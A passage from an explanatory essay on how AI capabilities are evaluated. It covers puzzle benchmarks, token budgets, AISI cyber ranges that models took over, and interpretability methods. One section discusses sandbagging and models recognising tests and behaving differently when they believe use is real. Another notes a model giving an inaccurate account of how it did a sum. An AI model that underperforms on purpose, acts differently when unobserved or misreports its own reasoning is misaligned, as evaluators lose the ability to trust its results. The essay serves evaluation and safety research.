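- The models may have run out of room. A list of moves for 13 disks would take about 80,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Shojaee and colleagues allowed. Some models had also cut a solution short, remarking that it would otherwise be too long.
- Some puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. With a boat for three, no solution exists for six or more pairs, so the models scored zero for failing to do the impossible.
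- The models could solve the Tower of Hanoi in another form. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

The second objection was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles in a later version. They also dropped towers with more than 12 disks. But the first objection doesn't explain most of the failures. A solution for eight disks needs only about 2,500 tokens, and the first illegal move came at around move 40 of 255. Lawsen acknowledges in the revised text that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that models stopped early by choice. The third objection is weaker than it looks, because many textbooks include programs for the Tower of Hanoi and a model could write one from memory.

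Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the first two objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still began to fail at about 8 disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it did far better than the models in the Apple paper. It reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, as well as small puzzles with a two-person boat. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, puzzles that have few solutions. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

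Something other than output length must explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. A simple possibility is that small mistakes add up, as in the ten-token answers from the dispute over emergent abilities. The same calculation for the Tower of Hanoi gives these chances of a perfect solution:

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
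| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Accumulating errors produce what looks like a sudden collapse, with no change in how the model works. This explanation also fits one of the Apple results well. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with 8 disks, which implies an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. At that rate it would solve only 3% with 9 disks, so a score of zero in the roughly 25 attempts each test used would not be surprising. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found similar evidence after giving the disks random labels so that memorized solutions wouldn't help. Accuracy fell as the number of moves increased, as a model of accumulating errors predicts, and the paper attributes the collapse to those errors rather than to a failure of reasoning.

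Some of the Apple findings are harder to explain this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after move 100 with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12. If the error rate were constant, the number of disks wouldn't affect when the first mistake came, although its position varies a lot by chance. The drop in the amount of reasoning also suggests that the models handled large puzzles differently from small ones.

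Supplying the algorithm didn't help. If the models had failed at the Tower of Hanoi because they didn't know the method, telling them should have helped. They seem to have known it but been unable to carry it out reliably for hundreds of moves. For this puzzle at least, the result arguably counts in the models' favor, though it is often taken as the most damning one. Shojaee and colleagues regard the failure as a limit on reasoning, and they deliberately gave the models no tools, as a teacher might ban software from an exam on integration. That makes sense for studying what a model can do alone, but the results are a poor guide to products that can write a short program and run it.

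A result of this kind can date quickly, as tests of more recent models show. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) tested general-purpose models without tools or examples on three other sets of hard puzzles. In April, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 puzzles in any set. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of the first 50 extreme Sudoku puzzles, all 50 from a set called Snowflake, and 26% of the mazes. Opus 5.5 still reached the output limit on 14 of the 23 Sudoku puzzles it failed, so 54% may understate how many it could solve with a higher limit.

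### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) asked models to do different tasks with the same concept. The models had to define it, then recognize examples, produce one, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. The 32 concepts were literary techniques, ideas from game theory and psychological biases. In the best-known case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a line with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that it didn't.

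Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam can test a student with a few questions because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so someone who answers the key questions correctly has usually grasped it. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, correct answers to the same questions may not show that they understand. Mancoridis and colleagues call this success without understanding a "potemkin", after the fake villages said to have been built to impress Catherine the Great.

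The models defined concepts correctly about 94% of the time. After a correct definition, their average "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for recognizing examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. Recognizing examples was a two-way choice, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means the models were wrong about 27% of the time, not 55%.

The study's weak point is its assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it. Physics teachers know many students who can state Newton's laws but misapply them, so a gap between definition and use is not unique to machines. To show that models differ from people in this respect, researchers would have to give people the same definitions and follow-up tasks, then compare the gaps. Rhyme is also an awkward example, because models have to infer how words sound from text. The models in the study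 date from 2024 and early 2025, and most of them answered without a long chain of reasoning first.

Regardless of that comparison, a correct definition was weak evidence that the models in the paper could apply a concept, so an evaluator who cares about applying it should test that directly.

### Performance and competence

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between competence, what speakers know about their language, and performance, what they do with it. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. Several replies to the experiments above argue that, in the same way, a model may have an ability but fail the test for some other reason.

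Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf developed this reply in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, where they describe two mistakes. One is to assume that a model fails because it lacks competence, while ignoring obstacles such as confusing instructions or too little room to work through the problem. The other is to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. If a model added numbers by an unusual procedure that worked for every pair, it would be odd to deny that it can add.

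An early comparison found that models did worse than people on sentences with clauses nested inside each other. But the people had received instructions and practice, while the models had seen only the test sentences. When the psychologist Andrew Lampinen put some examples in the prompt, a large model did as well as people or better.

A defender could blame any failure on some hidden obstacle, so this reply is useful only if someone then removes the suspected obstacle and tests the model again. Lampinen did this by adding examples, and the failure disappeared. In the Tower of Hanoi, asking for a few moves at a time removed the output limit, but the failure remained. A success can also come from something other than the ability being tested, as BERT's 77% showed.

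People also fail altered tests. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. About three-quarters solved it when the rule was about the legal drinking age, and almost none when it was about letters and numbers, although the logic was identical. McCoy and colleagues mention an experiment in which some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" then said that Jerry had played the violin. Few would conclude from these mistakes that people can't reason or understand English. An altered test can therefore show that models reason differently from people only if people have also taken both versions.

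That comparison needs a clear description of what each side was allowed. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, a philosophical paper on how to attribute abilities, Wu (2026) recommends stating which system has the ability, when, for which tasks, and with what inputs and resources. For a puzzle with 1,023 moves, the resources might decide the result. A person with three pegs on the table can see where every disk is, while a model without tools has to keep track of the disks in text. A fair test would give pegs to both or make both dictate the moves from memory. Both should also get the same instructions and practice, and the evaluators should check that both understand any new rule and that the puzzle has a solution.

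The comparison also depends on which people take the test. On the sentences by McCoy and colleagues, the scores of online participants and linguists differed by 21 points. If a model scored 85%, a researcher could truthfully report that it beat people or that it fell well short of them, depending on which group they used.

Finally, researchers should compare how far the model's and people's scores drop, but equal drops can mean different things. Suppose an alteration lowers a model's score from 98% to 90% and people's from 80% to 72%. Both lose 8 points, but the model now makes five times as many mistakes and people only 1.4 times as many. The model seems more fragile if the researcher compares the increase in mistakes this way, but not if they compare points lost, so a careful researcher reports all four scores.

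## What a failed test shows

If a model completes a task even once, without cheating or luck, it is able to do the task. A failure shows only that the model didn't complete it on that attempt, with that prompt and those tools. An evaluator who suspects that some obstacle caused the failure can remove that obstacle and test again, but nobody can remove every possible one.

Safety decisions often rest on failures. Before releasing a model, a company may want to show that it can't carry out a serious cyberattack, and the obvious evidence is that it tried and failed. Repeating the test helps less than one might expect. If a model fails $n$ independent attempts, the highest success rate $p$ that still fits the result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

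$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, and a hundred failures with a rate of up to 3%. At 3%, an attacker making a hundred attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation assumes that the attacker uses the evaluator's setup. If a different prompt or tool would let the model succeed most of the time, repeating the original test won't reveal it.

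### Why tests underestimate models

A model can score below its ability for many reasons. The prompt may be unclear, or may suit another model better. The agent may lack a tool that a real user would have. The evaluator may allow one attempt where a user could make fifty, or stop the model before it has finished. A model may also refuse a dangerous task it could do, so evaluators who want to measure ability often test a version with its safeguards disabled.

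Lack of further training is the hardest of these to deal with. BERT did well on McCoy and colleagues' sentences after further training, but that training may have taught it something new instead of drawing out an ability it already had. The difference matters to a researcher who wants to know what BERT had already learned, but much less to someone assessing danger. If an attacker with a copy of a model could cheaply train it to do something harmful, the original model's failure on a test is little evidence that the model is safe.

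### How far scores rise with more computing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the effect of computing budgets on test results in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than most published tests allow, and let each model submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts they told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other half they told it only that its answer had been saved.

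| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced math) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

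The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so each problem changes the score by about 8 percentage points. On HealthBench, models barely improved even with about 600 times the usual number of tokens, probably because they couldn't check their answers the way a programmer can by running a program.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they weren't. The smaller gain is closer to what a user with an unanswered question would get, but even that is too high, because a model earned credit if any of its answers was right. The gain with feedback is more relevant to cyberattacks, since an attacker can usually see whether an attempt has worked.

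AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports much bigger effects on the institute's own cybersecurity tasks. Models solved about 8% of these only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. It also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. An evaluator who kept the lower limit would have underestimated both what the models could do and how fast they were improving.

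A low token limit reduces performance most on longer tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person needs, from thousands of tokens for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. The same article reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the limit rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The gains in the table are smaller because published software tests already allow many millions of tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues counted only the improvement beyond that.

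Evaluators can check whether the token budget held a model back by plotting its score against the budget. If the score is still rising at the limit, it is a lower bound on what the model can do. If it has leveled off, more tokens probably won't help, although a new tool or further training still might.

### AISI's simulated company networks

AISI tests whether models can take over simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to attack it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this model was the first to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. At that success rate, five attempts would all fail about one time in six, so a test of only five attempts could have missed the ability.

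Mythos Preview failed on a second range, built around industrial equipment. AISI warned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary office computers. A later version of Mythos Preview soon completed both ranges, according to McFadyen and colleagues. That version may have been more capable, so its success doesn't prove that the earlier one could have succeeded.

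In December 2026 the institute reported on Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which has stronger security and no planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never took it over. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how those two models did so in every completed run without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, because an unrelated technical fault stopped its last run.

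Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, summarizes the conditions that AISI attached to this result:

- OpenAI's models ran with their safeguards disabled, so the result doesn't describe what the public versions will do.
- The network had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to the attack, and one standard Windows protection was switched off.
- It was small, with no real users and no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.
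- An error in the setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The last three conditions made the task easier than attacking a well-defended company, so the two successes are weaker evidence about real networks. The setup error also leaves some doubt about whether the models would have succeeded from the intended starting point. But the same conditions make GPT-5.6 Sol's failure stronger evidence, because a model that can't take over a network where nobody responds is unlikely to take over a similar one with active defenders.

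That inference still depends on how well the evaluators drew out GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities. AISI noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve results on the range. The time limit also matters. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, compared with 15.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If AISI had stopped every run after 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least half of the time and looked much less dangerous than it is. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens, about 29 times the limit AISI had earlier set on its smaller cybersecurity tasks, but it cost $168, which would stop few attackers.

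### When models recognize a test

A bigger budget won't help if a model is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. A model could sandbag only during tests if it could tell them from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness.

The simplest way to measure whether a model can tell a test from real use is to ask it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each record, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the purpose was to get something done or to assess the model. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers then calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination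 gives 1.

The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested did best. Elicitation affected the scores here too. Compared with questions chosen for each model, a fixed set that earlier researchers had chosen for GPT-4.1 lowered some models' scores by up to 0.08.

These numbers may partly reflect sensitivity to writing style, although Li and colleagues corrected for some of this. The records of real use came from public collections and had been produced by several different models, and every model tested judged sessions produced by Claude Opus 4.5 to be most like real use. Asking a model directly should also find more awareness than it would show unprompted, if it answers honestly, which nobody has established.

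Instead of asking a model whether it is being tested, evaluators can count how often it mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Apollo Research, an evaluation organization, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in up to a third of runs on some tests of deceptive behavior. The count is a minimum, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Researchers can also look for a signal of this recognition in the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found one in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. A similar earlier study, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), concluded that models may easily recognize the deception tests then in use as artificial.

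EvalDetectBench measures whether models recognize a test, not whether recognizing it changes their behavior. The best evidence that recognition affects behavior comes from experiments, also cited by Li and colleagues, in which researchers altered the internal activity associated with recognizing a test and the models' behavior on safety-relevant tasks changed. Recognition could make a model behave better because it thinks somebody is watching, or worse because it thinks the people in a simulation aren't real.

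Even a model that recognizes tests imperfectly could badly distort a safety test's results. Suppose a model can tell tests from real use 80% of the time, and misbehaves whenever it believes the situation is real. It will misbehave in 20% of tests and 80% of real sessions, so the tests will show a quarter of the true rate. No study has shown a current model behaving this consistently, but the example shows why a low rate of bad behavior is weaker evidence of safety when the model can recognize the test. Success at a difficult task is much less affected, provided the model didn't cheat. A model that takes over a network during a test has shown that it can take over that network, even if it suspected the test.

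### Decisions that depend on what models can't do

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that specify which abilities would require extra precautions. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for the model and was strengthening its safeguards. SecurityWeek reports that the classification requires additional safeguards before release.

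A rule of this kind rightly puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to act unless it can show that the ability is absent. But the rule works only if the company tests hard enough. A weak evaluation would have made it easier for OpenAI to rule out the Critical level.

The EU AI Act legally requires some developers to evaluate their models. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, to identify and reduce systemic risks. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and one natural argument would be that the model lacks dangerous abilities. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also commit to minimizing the risk that evaluators elicit a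 model's abilities poorly or that the model deceives them. The Act calls for standardized protocols, but Ulurmak and Kurban found no single broad safety protocol that evaluators had applied consistently to the leading models.

Tests alone may no longer be able to show that the best models lack an ability. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on more than the task scores, including poor choices the model made on an open-ended research task, the trend across earlier models, and information from Anthropic. This approach is reasonable, but its conclusion is more likely to be wrong than one based on a test that the model clearly fails.

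Anthropic relies on a similar judgment about its own models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe, and the first of its eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things without being caught. The report's stated limitations include the possibility that these capabilities are stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than Anthropic believes.

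METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, broadly agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their agreement is not an independent test of those limits. It also applies only to the models they considered. If limited capabilities keep the risk low, a more capable model needs a new assessment even if its safeguards and training are unchanged.

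A second review, based on much greater access to Anthropic's data, covered the risk from models that automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true if the threshold is well below the point of real danger, and it makes sense to set it there when evaluations may underestimate a model. The gap has to be large, since a bigger token budget alone made the best models' time horizon about seven times longer on AISI's cybersecurity tasks.

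## Evidence from inside the model

Two models can give the same answers by different procedures, and a test score reflects only the answers. For example, addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 is 126, which wraps around to 13. One program could store all 12,769 possible sums in a table, while another could add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. Both would score 100% on any test of these sums. Keller and Eisenmann describe the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry it out. A test score is direct evidence only about the problem the system solves.

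How a model reaches its answers matters when conditions change. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a version of GPT-2 that reliably sorted movie reviews into positive and negative. Researchers looked inside the model and found that it relied partly on actors' names, because some appeared mostly in positive reviews and others mostly in negative ones. Swapping the names often reversed the model's classification. An evaluator could have found this from the outputs alone, but only by thinking to swap the names.

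### Probes and interventions

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Many researchers think models represent a property, such as a text being about a bridge, by shifting these numbers in a particular direction.

A probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a property can be read from the activations. Researchers run the model on many inputs for which they know the right label, record the activations at one layer, and train the classifier to predict the label. They then test it on new inputs. A linear probe, the simplest type, calculates

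$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

where $x$ is the list of activations and the probe learns the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. It predicts that the property is present if $s$ is positive. With only two activations, weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of −1, activations of 3 and 1 give a score of 4 (present), while activations of 1 and 4 give −3 (absent).

A successful probe shows that the information is in the model's activations but, as Wu points out, not that the model uses it. For example, the moves in a board game determine the position, so a powerful enough probe could compute the position from activations that record only the moves. Researchers check for this by probing an untrained network of the same design. But even if the trained network does compute the position, its later layers might not use it.

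Researchers use interventions to test whether a model uses the information they find in its activations. They change the activations partway through the computation, let the model finish, and see whether the output changes as expected. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a well-known case in which Anthropic's researchers found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet associated with the Golden Gate Bridge and fixed it at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." This shows that the direction affects the output, but such an extreme change is a crude test. A better test makes a small change for which the researchers know exactly what the new output should be.

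### Othello-GPT

The board game Othello makes that possible. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, which changes the trapped discs' color. One move can therefore change many squares, and a disc's current color depends on the moves made since it was placed.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a small GPT model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was a token such as "E3", and the model was never given the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. To check whether the model had memorized games, the researchers trained another copy on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.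 Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty got more than 20% of squares wrong. A small neural network used as a probe got only 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got at least 25% wrong on an untrained model, so training had added information about the board.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The model tracks which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, rather than which are black. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a single weighted sum can't give a disc's color on both. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for the colors.

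Li and colleagues then changed the activations until their probe's output showed one disc as flipped, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had eight legal moves, they took the model's top eight and counted both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect more simply, by adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer.

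The impossible boards are the most convincing part, because the model can't have seen which moves follow from them. Together with the probes, these results are strong evidence that the model computes the state of the board and uses it to choose moves. It also seems to take shortcuts, since Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the legal moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board was. Wu adds that being able to use a representation of one game doesn't establish that a system could work out the structure of an unfamiliar one.

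### Circuit tracing

Probing works well for Othello because researchers know what the board should look like. For an ordinary question to a chatbot, they may not know which intermediate steps to look for. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that traces a model's response to a prompt back to the internal features that produced it.

The main obstacle is that one neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. A model has to represent far more properties than it has neurons, so it lets their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Circuit tracing gets around this in four steps:

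1. Researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate part of the model. It has many units, but training allows only a few to be active at once, so each tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as Texas.
2. They run a prompt and calculate how much each active unit contributes to later units and to the output.
3. They draw these contributions as a graph, which starts with millions of connections, and keep the ones that matter most.
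4. They suppress or strengthen some of the features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The model used the fact that Dallas is in Texas without writing it down, although a direct connection from Dallas to Austin also contributed.

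The researchers used the suppression test on a medical prompt that described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active and led to the answer "visual disturbances". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's top suggestion became decreased appetite, a sign of another diagnosis whose features had also been active.

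The model added 36 and 59 using two paths at once. One estimated that the answer was near 92, and the other used the final digits to work out that it ended in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the true answer for the two paths together to give exactly 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which it had not used.

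A graph covers only one prompt, and the transcoder only approximates the model. In small networks whose workings are known, transcoders have sometimes reduced a computation with several steps to a single step. That kind of error would leave an intermediate step like Texas out of the graph, not add a false one. The suppression tests are better evidence than the graphs alone because researchers run them on the model itself.

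### The taxi model and the missing map

A network can predict a system well without learning how the system works, so the Othello-GPT result may not generalize. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training models on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, and the model had to predict the next turn. The most accurate model, trained on random routes, chose legal turns 99% of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from the routes it generated, the map included impossible streets. The model also did much worse when they forced it to take detours by replacing three-quarters of its turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. They concluded that the model was "very far from recovering the true street map".

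Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside this model in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) and found a map after all. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the model's activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the activations to change the taxi's encoded location to another intersection next to its destination. The model then chose the correct turn from the new location in 93% of 200 tests, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

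Detours failed because the model lost track of where it was. It stored thousands of intersections in overlapping directions, and on long routes the signal for the true location weakened until a wrong one sometimes took over. Training routes typically started 9 moves from the destination, but the pairs of points used to test the map were a median of 32 moves apart. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true location after each move, the share of detours completed rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This supports their explanation, although more than a quarter of the detours still failed.

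They also measured models trained on more efficient routes, and here the internal evidence agrees with Vafa's conclusion:

| Training routes | Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy | Rides without an illegal turn | Detours completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest, with random variation | 17.1% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random | 99.6% | 91.5% | 63.1% |

Random routes pass through the same intersection in many different ways, which may make a model more likely to learn the map. The model trained on shortest routes was also smaller than the other two, but the second row suggests that size was not the main problem. For a passenger, a model's behavior matters more than its internal map, and Vafa's detours exposed a weakness in all three models. The internal evidence shows that the remedy may differ, with two models needing to learn the streets and the third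 needing to keep better track of its position.

In 2025 Vafa and other colleagues reported a similar failure in physics. Models trained on the paths of planets predicted those paths accurately, but did not apply Newton's laws when the researchers adapted the models to related physics tasks. The taxi result is a reason to look inside such a model before concluding that it has learned nothing about gravity, but it is not evidence that the model contains Newton's law of gravity. Predicting an orbit may not require that law, since Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them.

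### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that a model can have three kinds of understanding, each with its own internal sign. They treat understanding as a grasp of connections, which is only one of several philosophical accounts.

- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. The sign is a feature such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which responded to descriptions in several languages and to pictures.
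- State-of-the-world understanding connects things as they happen to be. Its signs include stored links between features, such as Michael Jordan and basketball, and a state that the model updates as it goes, such as Othello-GPT's board.
- Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that generates them. The sign is a circuit, a group of components that together carry out a general procedure.

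Addition modulo 113 is an example of a principle that a model can learn. In a 2023 experiment, Nanda and others trained a tiny model on some of the sums. It soon got all the training sums right but most of the others wrong, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

The model had learned to treat numbers as angles. It turns $a$ and $b$ into positions on a circle and adds the angles, so the total wraps around by itself. Each candidate answer $c$ then gets a score of roughly

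$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where each $k$ is a different speed around the circle. With $k = 1$, the right answer contributes 1 to the sum, but its neighbors contribute 0.998, which is almost a tie. Higher speeds separate the neighbors better but create new near-ties elsewhere: with $k = 2$, an answer that is off by 56 also contributes 0.998. The model used five speeds, and only the right answer does well on all of them. By disabling either this circuit or everything else at different points in training, the researchers could measure how well the rule and the memorized sums each worked on their own. They could therefore make the distinction that a perfect test score can't.

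### Mixed mechanisms

Few results from larger models are this clean. Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, including general procedures, memorized answers and narrow rules. Even Othello-GPT has rules that apply only when someone plays a particular square and certain neighboring squares are occupied.

A model may use several mechanisms for the same task, which complicates any claim that it understands something because it contains the right circuit. One study found a circuit that checked whether an argument was logically valid, but other mechanisms could override it when the premises were implausible. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" than one about apples being fruits. In another study, twenty searches of GPT-2 found several circuits that could do the same task and overlapped little. If researchers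 disable one circuit and the answer stays the same, another may have taken over.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that piecemeal methods don't always count against understanding, because several can combine into a reliable procedure, as in the sum of 36 and 59. This seems right for that sum, but reliability depends on the range of cases the combination can handle. If the estimate is off by more than 5 for larger numbers, the same method will be wrong by 10. Queloz and Beckmann attribute understanding only when a sound mechanism is present, the case at hand activates it correctly, and it controls the output. The taxi model had the map but failed the second condition on long routes.

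### From small models to large ones

Othello-GPT and the addition model show that training on prediction can produce a representation of a board or a general rule. They don't show how often this happens in a model trained on general text. Othello has 64 squares with three possible states each, so researchers could check the whole board. Nobody has a similar list of what a chatbot should represent when it reads a contract. Beckmann and Queloz report that newer and larger models trained on Othello developed similar representations of the board, which is evidence about the effect of model size but not of broader training.

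Some mechanisms do reappear in general-purpose models. Llama 3.1 8B uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary addition and for questions such as "Which month is eight months after June?" It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Other researchers found that Llama 3 relies on many arithmetic rules that each work only for a limited range of numbers. Both findings may be right, since a circuit used for many tasks can be made up of specialized parts.

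More parameters give a model more room for both general procedures and memorization. Queloz and Beckmann cite several arguments that large networks tend toward simpler solutions, but larger models don't always perform better. Among the taxi models, a narrower version trained on random routes completed 77.5% of detours, compared with 63.1% for the large one, although the narrower model's internal map was no better overall.

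For now, detailed findings about large models mostly concern particular prompts or narrow tasks. They can show that Claude 3.5 Haiku used Texas as an intermediate step before answering Austin, but not how often it takes such steps when answering geography questions. Outsiders also need access to a model's parameters to repeat the work. According to Neuronpedia, a site for exploring models' features, the open library for circuit tracing began with models of about 1 and 2 billion parameters and later added one with 4 billion, all far smaller than the models at the top of the leaderboards.

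## Performance in real work and on unsolved problems

A hospital considering a chatbot can use a randomized trial to learn what happens when patients or staff use it. Test scores and diagrams of the model's circuits can't show this. Researchers randomly assign who uses the model, or which tasks allow it, so apart from luck the model is the only difference between the groups. Field studies lack this control, but they can follow ordinary work for months. Unlike most benchmarks, both kinds of study include people who leave out important details and tasks that nobody has cleaned up for grading.

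### Chatbots and medical decisions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) tested whether chatbots help people make medical decisions. Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, ran the trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a sudden, severe headache. They named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Bean's team randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

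| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
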